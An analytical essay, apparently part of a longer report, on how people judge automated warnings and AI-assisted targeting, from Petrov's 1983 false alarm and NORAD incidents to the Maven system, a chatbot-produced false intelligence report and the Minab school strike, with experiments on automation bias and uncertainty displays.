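The sensor check was enough to show that the warnings were false, even when the displayed attack was coherent. Officers could make this check on their own post's boards, but they had to talk to other posts to discover that their numbers differed. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to Brown describes a secure telephone link over which the posts could immediately overrule a false display. The link was an interim measure after 3 June, to last until a review of the system was complete.

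### Five missiles in 1983

The Soviet warning came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". The system automatically sent the alarm to higher command.

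The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. This was weak evidence that the alarm was real, because a system can work as designed and still misinterpret a signal. An investigation later found that the software had wrongly processed the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. According to Russia Matters, the cause was sunlight reflected from cloud tops.

Operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and saw no missiles. This check was less independent than the American one because the picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, but it bypassed the software that had made the mistake. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. He reached this judgement in under five minutes, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001).

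Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in a tense year, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier, and he did not fully trust it. He also said, in an interview quoted by RFE/RL, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." In WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), he recalled that he could not move at first and felt as if he were "sitting on a hot frying pan".

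Some accounts add that Soviet ground radars detected no missiles. Russia Matters lists this among Petrov's reasons, while Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the radars would have picked up real missiles only minutes later. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the comparable American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, so if Petrov decided within five minutes, a real attack would still have been below the horizon. The lack of radar detections was therefore probably weak evidence at that point, and more likely confirmed a decision he had already made.

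Petrov may have remembered a check that came later as a reason for his decision. The incident remained secret until the early 1990s, so he was describing his reasoning years after he had learned that he was right. WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) quotes an interview he gave 33 years after the event. There is no reason to think he was dishonest, but Mosier's pilots were also sincere when they remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

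Podvig considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. The alarm probably reached the General Staff, but he has found no evidence that anyone there considered acting on it. At most, he argues, the leadership would have sent a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before firing. Petrov was not certain of any of this and might have thought much more depended on his report.

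### How likely is an attack when the alarm sounds?

Petrov's belief that a surprise attack was unlikely gave him good reason to doubt the alarm, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the warning system always detects an attack but also gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would signal a real attack, even though the system is right on 99.9% of days.

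Political tension raises this figure because it makes an attack more likely before any warning arrives. Tension was high in the autumn of 1983, when Soviet forces had just shot down a Korean airliner and the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The table shows the effect, again with invented figures. Its last two columns add a separate radar that detects 95% of real attacks and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of reporting an attack when there is none, independently of the first system.

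| Chance of attack that day | After an alarm | If the radar then sees nothing | If the radar also reports an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 99.9% |

The right response to the same alarm can thus be very different in a quiet month and in a crisis. The rise may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because exercises and missile tests during a crisis can also cause more false alarms. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that the American incidents could have gone worse if tension had been higher or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for training, and one briefly looked like a threat to the United States. If this had coincided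 with the faulty chip's messages, officers would have found real launches on their direct displays.

An alarm can justify precautions even when a real attack is unlikely. At a probability of 1%, it may be sensible to start a bomber's engines, but it would be madness to launch missiles. The size of the reported attack also affects how likely it is to be real. Suppose 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles, while half of all false alarms show five. A report of only five missiles would then reduce a 50% probability of attack to about 2%. This reasoning could mislead an officer if another country launched a few missiles by accident, or began an attack with a small strike on the leadership.

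This calculation is still needed when a warning system reports high confidence. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), in October 1979 one of three radars on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. High confidence may have meant only that the object's path closely resembled a missile's, without accounting for how rare such attacks are.

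In 1979, SAC and the Pentagon also displayed the simulated attack, but NORAD's computer had sent it to them, so their screens added no evidence. Using the table's figures, an officer who counted the Pentagon's screen as independent confirmation would have wrongly raised the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to about 90%. By contrast, differences between the posts' displays in June 1980 were useful evidence. Posts that receive the same message should show the same numbers, so the differences pointed to a fault in the message system.

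### Was human judgement the safeguard?

American officials found these incidents reassuring. Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm showed the system was designed so that human judgement could override computer mistakes. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the electronic part of the system had failed in 1980 but that "the human part correctly evaluated it". Podvig describes a Soviet incident that also supports this view. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction automatically ordered about thirty missile-force command centres to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake.

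The 2023 reconstruction is more sceptical, arguing that having a human in the loop guarantees nothing. Operators with clean satellite and radar data still gave a lot of weight to random numbers on a screen, partly because their checklists told them to. No checklist let them record that they distrusted the display without knowing what was wrong with it. The senators had also doubted that a checklist could cover every situation, but they did not say how officers should balance procedure against judgement.

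The American officers judged well largely because they had other evidence to check the warnings against. Without the direct sensor displays, those at SAC in November 1979 would have had only a convincing picture of an attack and a colleague at NORAD who was looking at the same picture. Petrov is the better example of personal judgement, since he had only the satellite picture and general reasons for doubt. But other people would have assessed the alarm after him, and Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised it as false anyway.

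Three false alarms that ended safely are also weak evidence that the safeguards were strong. If each alarm had carried a 20% chance of disaster, all three would still have ended safely about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The sample is biased too, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to record it. The many routine alarms are a larger sample and show that crews regularly distinguished harmless signals from threatening ones, but most of those signals never looked much like an attack.

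Even a perfect record of dismissing false alarms doesn't show that people can tell them from real ones. No real attack came in these years, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have been right each time. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, perhaps planted by the enemy.

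After June 1980, NORAD stopped using attack messages to test its lines and added a display that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack. According to the NORAD briefing paper, SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in the warning or until SAC had direct data from the sensors. The new rule made needless alerts less likely, but waiting would use up some of the few minutes the bombers would have to escape a real attack. GAO found in 1985 that false reports were still occurring.

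## What changes when AI ranks the targets or writes the intelligence report?

When AI proposes targets or writes reports, the people who approve them have more conclusions to judge and see less of how each was reached. In the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, software tracked or classified aircraft already near the crew. By 2026 the US military was also using AI to search images for possible targets, help plan strikes and write up intelligence. Two mistakes that year drew attention to these uses. A chatbot's error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, and US missiles hit an Iranian school, though an outdated database probably mattered more than the AI in the school strike.

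### From data feed to proposed strike

The Maven Smart System is a digital map that combines military data, marks possible targets and helps staff plan strikes. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and the software company Palantir now builds the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that the version at Central Command (Centcom), which directs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.

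Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything they label as a possible target. A person reviews the label. If the user selects the target, the software lists the weapons and aircraft that could strike it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike in the same program and watch the result.

In these public demonstrations, the software ranks ways of striking a target, not the targets themselves. Its role in choosing targets is less clear, although officials have described staff using it to prepare target lists for the war with Iran.

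Maven also contains large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In Mosley's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026), a radio interview, Manson said that Anthropic's model Claude helps with the steps that lead up to a decision, including preparing a target for sign-off and matching it to a weapon. GZERO Media (2026), also citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

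At 5,000 targets a day, one reviewer working around the clock would have 17 seconds per target. Ten reviewers on duty at all times would have just under three minutes per target. The military has not published how many people review targets, and it does not strike everything that Maven can process. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 9,000 by late March. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Manson told Tech Policy Press that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

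### What the reviewer can see

Manson described the display to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", with white dots that carry coordinates, elevation and friend-or-foe status. According to CSIS, users can switch easily between types of sensor without leaving the map. A reviewer with enough time could therefore look at the picture inside a yellow box and judge whether it shows a missile launcher.

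The reasons for a model's label are harder to see. GZERO Media describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first, but came around and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". He could see little about why the machine had flagged each target.

His change of mind fits the loop in which people trust an aid more and check it less, but his clicking does not prove he had stopped checking. If 98 of every 100 proposed targets are valid, a perfect reviewer accepts 98 and someone who never looks accepts 100, so an observer could hardly tell them apart.

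Knowing how a model works matters most when conditions change. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US used Maven to support Ukrainian forces. Manson told Mosley that the computer vision had been trained on images of the Middle East and did badly at finding Russian tanks in snow. A user who knew about the training images could have predicted this, rather than having to learn it from mistakes in the yellow boxes.

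Changing the model causes a similar problem. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over limits on the use of Claude, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. People who had learned where Claude tended to make mistakes would have to learn this again for its replacement, even though the map around it might look the same.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

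The table's middle column gives the sequence of events from Ynetnews and Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which retold what CNN's sources described. The last column is inference, because the sources did not describe what the chatbot wrote.

| Step | What CNN's sources described | How signs of doubt could have disappeared |
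|---|---|---|
| 1 | Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplies information about the ship's cargo manifest | A manifest can describe goods vaguely or wrongly |
| 2 | An analyst at Special Operations Command asks a chatbot to assess it, and the chatbot combines public sources with classified intercepts | The answer may have mixed recorded facts with guesses |
| 3 | The chatbot misidentifies the cargo | One answer may have replaced several possible ones |
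| 4 | The analyst uses AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports | Readers were used to trusting that format |
| 5 | The report circulates, and forces prepare to intercept the ship | Readers had the report but perhaps not the manifest or the chatbot's answer |

An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose the chatbot wrote that a metal part "could be used in a centrifuge, but also has many industrial uses". In a summary, this might be shortened to "a possible centrifuge part", and in the final report to "centrifuge components". Each version is shorter and easier to read. But the real chatbot's answer may have expressed no doubt to begin with, in which case the second use of AI didn't remove any doubt and only made a wrong answer look more official.

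The evidence for the near miss comes from unnamed people. Four told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, and it is not clear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one.

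Officials stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after they examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. The published accounts do not explain why officials looked again. It could have been a routine check or one person's suspicion. They had to look beyond the finished report, much as officers in the false nuclear alarms checked the sensor data behind the main display.

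Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst fairly well, since the analyst passed on a chatbot's answer that a closer look could have shown was wrong. It fits the officers who planned the boarding less well, because they may not have known that an automated aid was involved, and so were trusting what looked like a colleague's work, as the captain of the Vincennes trusted his crew. A label showing that AI had written the report would at least have given them a reason to ask for the manifest.

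Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it. One source said that such errors had occurred before, and people in the military have told Manson about chatbots that reported attacks that never happened.

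### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

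The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that others later reviewed the building without updating that database.

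According to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline above, because images from 2019 should have shown the walls and playground. The images may have been older than reported or not sharp enough, or the people who studied them may have seen what the database had led them to expect.

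The latest official findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". By 21 September the US had not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released its own report, although officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months.

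### What Maven did and what people expected of it

Nobody has established that Maven nominated the school. The officials said that the site went into Maven with its old military classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The site was therefore already in the military's records, and Maven did not discover it by searching images. The software could have ranked it highly, or staff could have chosen it while working in the software. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

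The officials did blame overreliance on AI. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If the officials are right, this was an unusual error of omission. Students in the flight-simulator experiments missed events because a real alarm failed to sound, whereas Centcom staff seem to have been reassured by the absence of warnings that Maven was not built to give.

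Blaming Maven for the omission would require showing that people working without it would have noticed the school. Earlier reviewers had failed to correct the database. In 1999, long before Maven, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of a wrongly labelled map. Manson told Mosley that no AI can overcome a wrong label in a database unless someone sets it up to check other sources.

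But the way Centcom used Maven may have removed chances to catch the mistake. The officials said target lists that had taken staff hours to prepare in past conflicts now took several minutes. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike left less time to finalise the targets. The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised questions. Their account supports overreliance as one of several causes, but does not show how much overreliance contributed.

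### Adding a check to the software

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a Bloomberg report of 22 September cited by Keating. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The person did not report how many errors they missed or how often they flagged good intelligence, and we would need both figures to judge how well they work.

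The check could also encourage the expectation that contributed to the strike. Suppose 10 sites on a list have outdated classifications, and reviewers would find five of them without the software check. The table shows how many would remain undetected with the check, if the software and the reviewers miss sites independently.

| Sites the software finds | Reviewers look as carefully as before | Reviewers leave it to the software |
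|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 remains | 2 remain |
| 4 of 10 | 3 remain | 6 remain |

With the weaker check, reviewers who stopped looking would miss more than they did before they had the software. The check's usefulness also depends on what data it can access. A check limited to the main targeting database would have missed the 2019 analyst's remarks, which were in another system. Manson suggested comparing targets with public maps, which would add a source outside the military's own records and could help if the school was marked on one.

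### Why fluent answers are hard to reject

Unlike a label on a yellow box, a chatbot's answer comes with an explanation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania report three experiments, with 1,372 participants, that tested what people do when the explanation is wrong. Each participant answered seven puzzles designed to have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

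In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious but wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short and confident explanation. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Across all three experiments, the rate was 73%.

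| First experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 73% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. People without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. If people who had one but did not consult it did equally well, those who consulted it when it was wrong got about 19% right, which is 27 more errors per 100 puzzles than people made without a chatbot. This estimate is rough, because people who ask for help may be worse at puzzles to begin with.

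Access to the chatbot also helped on balance. If the chatbot were right half the time, people with access would average about 51% correct, compared with 46% without it. Assuming they behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, access would have raised their average as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Following it was not a foolish policy for someone who found the puzzles hard, even though it was a poor strategy on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong.

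The findings on confidence are more worrying. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and chatbot users who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. The researchers compared the groups after the task, so the result does not show that confidence grew as people used the chatbot.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. A 30-second limit in the second experiment did not reliably change how often people followed wrong answers, but it made them less accurate and less likely to find the right answer when they rejected a wrong one. A reviewer in a hurry may therefore sense that something is wrong with a target without having time to work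 out what it is.

Feedback mattered even more in a study of conversations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed some assistants to argue for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time, and a consistently right one 38%.

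Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, whereas the loop described earlier would suggest that trust builds gradually. The questions were difficult, and students in a preliminary test got 47% right when choosing between two options, so participants had little knowledge of their own to judge the assistants by.

People who choose targets may seldom learn whether they chose correctly. Maven's users can watch a strike on video, but the video may show only that the missile hit the building they selected. It took an inquiry to establish how a school came to be on the target list, and mistakenly choosing a warehouse might never prompt one.

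AI advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer a question. Those with AI advice almost never did, although the advice was usually wrong. They were about two and a half times as confident as people without it, and when nothing was at stake they gave more answers but fewer correct ones. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this. If analysts react the same way, those who consult a chatbot could rule out "we cannot identify the cargo" before they start writing an intelligence report.

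None of these experiments tested working analysts. The West Point cadets' low rate of following wrong advice suggests that professional training may help, but the cadets saw a one-word recommendation rather than a persuasive explanation.

### The dispute over Lavender

The argument about human approval began before the war with Iran. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system for identifying members of Hamas. According to the report, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its output early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. In 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

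The disagreement is partly about whether analysts assessed each person themselves. A database that brought the files together could have improved their work if they studied each file independently. But if they only confirmed a name on a list, it matters little whether the military calls the list a database or AI.

The 10% figure is also ambiguous, because "90% accurate" could describe two very different systems. Suppose an area has 100,000 men, 2,000 of them militants. If 10% of the people the software flags are not militants, 200 names on a list of 2,000 are wrong. If the software instead misclassifies 10% of each group, it flags 1,800 militants and 9,800 other men, so about 84% of the names on the list are wrong.

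Commanders can reduce such errors by requiring a higher score before the software lists a name. This is a real form of human control, and it could prevent more mistakes than a tired reviewer would. But a higher threshold also misses more militants, and it works only if commanders know the error rate at each score. Even then, someone has decided in advance how many wrong names are acceptable, and the reviewer may not know that limit.

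### Does approval become a formality?

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One of CNN's sources said there was no real guidance on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths. Manson worries that the process leading up to a commander's decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

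CSIS takes the opposite view, that Maven can speed up targeting without reducing the quality of analysis or judgement. Its best argument is that analysts used to spend little of their time on analysis. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said that they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS also cites exercises in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

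Whether faster software improves judgement depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. Suppose a team spends 97 hours collecting data on a set of targets and three hours analysing them, and software cuts the collecting to 10 hours. The team could spend the remaining 90 hours on analysis, 30 times as much as before. Or it could process more than seven times as many targets, spending no more time analysing each one. Before the attack on Iran, the demand for a large first strike pushed Centcom towards processing more targets.

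CSIS offers evidence on speed and staffing. A cell of 20 people that works as fast as 2,000 may also be as accurate, but CSIS gives no error rates for either. Manson has heard other reassurances, including that chatbots in military systems automatically test their answers for a bias towards escalation, but she told Mosley that she had not seen this happen. Some users are critical, however, and as late as 2023 one senior commander gave Maven a C-plus.

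The share of targets that reviewers approve does not show how well they catch errors, because they should approve most targets from an accurate system. A better test would mix targets with known errors, such as a school listed as a barracks, with valid ones and count how many of the false targets reviewers reject at normal working speed. Telling reviewers the result immediately might also make them more careful, as feedback and payment together did for Shaw and Nave's participants. The military would have to run the test in exercises, since a false target planted in a live system could lead to a real strike.

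## Do people decide better when the display shows its uncertainty?

People often decide better when a display shows its uncertainty, but the benefit depends on the task and the form of the display. The evidence is strongest for weather forecasts. Military experiments have been small, and most compared ways of showing uncertainty without testing whether showing it helped. In two that did test this, showing uncertainty did not improve accuracy, and people became less cautious about calling targets hostile.

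### What each form tells the user

| Form | Example | What the user learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ellipse | An outline around a ship's symbol | Where the ship probably is | Whether the identity is right |
| Blurred or degraded symbol | A "hostile" symbol that partly dissolves | Roughly how sure the identity is | The exact probability |
| Probability number | "62% hostile" | How sure the software is | Which evidence the number reflects |
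| Range | "Arrives between 14:10 and 14:40" | The likely limits | Which times within them are most likely |
| Set of possible outcomes | One ship drawn in several places | The alternatives | Possibilities that the software never considered |
| Age of data | "Last seen 3 hours ago" | When the sensor last detected the object | Where it has gone since |

An uncertainty ellipse means little unless users know how often it contains the true position. If a ship's position has a standard error of 1 km on each axis and the errors follow a bell curve, a circle with a radius of 1 km contains the ship 39% of the time. A circle that contains it 95% of the time needs a radius of 2.45 km. Both circles describe the same data, but the smaller one makes the position look more precise.

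Users also have to interpret the age of a report, and a user in a hurry may not work out how far a ship could have sailed since. Software could calculate that distance and show it as a circle that grows until a new report arrives.

### One aircraft, 62% likely to be hostile

Suppose there is a 62% chance that an aircraft is hostile. The crew can fire, hold fire, or take another reading before deciding. H is the loss from leaving a hostile aircraft alone, N is the loss from shooting down one that is not hostile, and D is the loss from the delay if the crew takes another reading. For simplicity, we assume that a missile always hits.

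The expected loss from firing is 0.38 × N, where 0.38 is the probability that the aircraft is an airliner and N is the loss from destroying one. The expected loss from holding fire is 0.62 × H, where 0.62 is the probability that the aircraft is hostile and H is the loss from an unopposed attack on the ship. If there is no time for another reading, firing is better only when N is less than about 1.6 times H (0.62 / 0.38). A crew that considers destroying an airliner twice as bad as an unopposed attack should therefore hold fire, even though the aircraft is probably hostile.

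Suppose that another reading would be right 90% of the time, independently of the existing evidence, and that the crew would follow it. The chance of leaving a hostile aircraft alone would be 6.2% (0.62 × 0.1), and the chance of shooting down a non-hostile one would be 3.8% (0.38 × 0.1). The expected loss would therefore be 0.062 × H + 0.038 × N + D. The table sets H at 100.

| N | D | Fire | Hold fire | Take another reading | Best choice |
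|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 62 | 17 | Fire |
| 300 | 10 | 114 | 62 | 28 | Take another reading |
| 2,000 | 10 | 760 | 62 | 92 | Hold fire |
| 300 | 60 | 114 | 62 | 78 | Hold fire |

When the penalty for delay is 10, firing is best if N is below about 47, holding fire is best if N is above about 1,200, and taking another reading is best in between. If the penalty is more than about 50, another reading is never worth taking.

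A plain red symbol can look the same at 62% and at 99%, so it hides how close the decision is. With N at 300 and D at 10, the best choice is to take another reading at 62% but to fire at 99%, where the expected loss is 3 from firing and 20 from another reading.

Showing the crew the number 62% would not be enough either, because they would need to know what it was based on to choose a check that could change it. In the earlier example, it was based on an aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query, so a second query would not count as an independent reading.

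### Submarine officers and the range of a target

The crew of a submarine that only listens for sound can tell the direction of another vessel but not its distance. They have to estimate its range, course and speed from how its direction changes, and several answers usually fit. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, asked 15 US submarine officers to decide when they knew a target's position well enough to fire a torpedo. Each officer did this once with the possible answers drawn on maps and plots, and once with the answers listed in a table.

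The torpedo would have hit 80% of the time when officers used the drawings and 62% when they used the table. Officers who taught skills needed for the task, such as tactics, did equally well with both. Those who taught other subjects, such as navigation, would have hit 75% of the time with the drawings, close to the first group's 84%. This second group averaged 54% across both displays, which implies a hit rate of about a third with the table.

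The drawings seem to have saved mental work. As the officers talked through the problem, 27% of their remarks involved something they had worked out in their heads when they used the drawings, compared with 31% when they used the table. They also decided slightly sooner with the drawings, though that difference could be due to chance.

These results are suggestive at best. The gap between 80% and 62% amounts to about three torpedoes in 15. The paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, although 15 officers with two runs each should have produced 30 results. Both displays showed uncertainty, because submarine officers are so used to seeing it that the researchers considered it impossible to leave out. The experiment supports drawing positional uncertainty on the map, but it can't show how much worse the officers would have done with a single symbol and no indication of uncertainty.

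In 1994, Kirschenbaum and Arruda compared an ellipse with a verbal description of the uncertainty in a similar task. The ellipse led to better estimates of range only when the sea was noisy and the software had modelled the conditions properly. This makes sense because an ellipse adds little when the position is already clear, and one based on a poor model can be wrong.

### Blurred symbols and labelled targets

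Identity is harder to draw than position because it has no natural place on a map. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested symbols degraded or blended to suggest doubt about whether a radar contact was friendly or hostile. People could sort and rank these symbols by how uncertain they looked. In a second experiment, participants identified contacts on a simulated radar screen that showed degraded symbols alone, degraded symbols with probabilities, or clear symbols with probabilities. Those who saw only the degraded symbols did better than the other participants on some measures and equally well on the rest.

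A blurred symbol can work as well as a number, at least when the task is to choose between two identities. *Displaying uncertainty* (Bisantz and colleagues, 2005) reports later experiments that found few differences between formats, but people performed better when the display was more specific about the uncertainty. Blurring has drawbacks, however. In a test of cockpit symbols, people read changes of shape much more accurately than degraded symbols.

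Adding text to a symbol that already shows uncertainty may help or hinder people's decisions. A review by Australia's DST Group, a government defence research organisation, describes a target-identification task in which people did worse when the display added a written confidence level to such a symbol. The task may be from Finger and Bisantz's experiment, in which case it adds no new evidence.

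*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) describes a simulated battle on the Tactical Awareness Kit, a military map display. AI software identified targets, and the map showed the software's uncertainty in one of two ways. One design put the probabilities in a label beside the target. The other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the details. Users had the best situation awareness with the labels.

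The labels may have worked better because people saw the numbers without having to look for them. The test included few users and measured how well they understood the situation, but better understanding does not guarantee better decisions. Similarly, the DST Group's review warns that users can be satisfied with a display without understanding it well. The Navy users also preferred realistic displays that served them worse.

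### When showing doubt led to more "hostile" labels

The experiment most relevant to an air-defence crew produced a worrying result. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (Riveiro and colleagues, 2014), 22 experienced air traffic operators had a few minutes to identify and prioritise aircraft. Half used a display that showed uncertainty, and half used one that didn't. The uncertainty display drew a semi-transparent circle around each uncertain position, varied line thickness with the accuracy of the sensor data, and rated each track's quality from 0 to 1.

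The operators who saw the uncertainty needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. However, they were no more accurate, and they gave aircraft higher priorities and labeled them "hostile" or "suspect" more often. The researchers suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake and they see uncertainty.

Assuming the worst is sensible if the next step is to watch an aircraft more closely, but it can kill passengers if the next step is to fire. The worst outcome might then be that the aircraft is an airliner. The operators may have focused on one kind of mistake, the H in the 62% example, and thought too little about N. With only about 11 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

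Soldiers in virtual reality also became somewhat less cautious. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) analysed data from 29 US soldiers who had to decide from an approaching figure's camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. A box surrounded the figure in all three conditions. In two of them, software also showed its changing estimate of the threat, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of 10 dots. An estimate of 75% filled three-quarters of the bar or eight dots.

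Neither version reduced errors overall. With the box alone, soldiers were more careful about calling a figure an enemy than about calling it a friend, which the researchers attribute to training against friendly fire. For distant figures in clear camouflage, about 18% of their "enemy" decisions were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friend" decisions. With the dots, the error rates were 33% and 37%, so most of the extra care had disappeared. The bar had a similar effect. Soldiers remained careful in every condition when judging nearby figures, which they could see well.

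The estimates are imprecise, but they fit a pattern from the experiments with cues, in which people relied on an aid more when they could not see the target well. Timing may also have contributed, because the software's estimate was least accurate when the figure was far away, and soldiers took only 3.3 seconds on average to respond. The dots showed that the estimate was uncertain, but many soldiers may have acted on it before it improved.

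### Whether uncertainty makes officers wait

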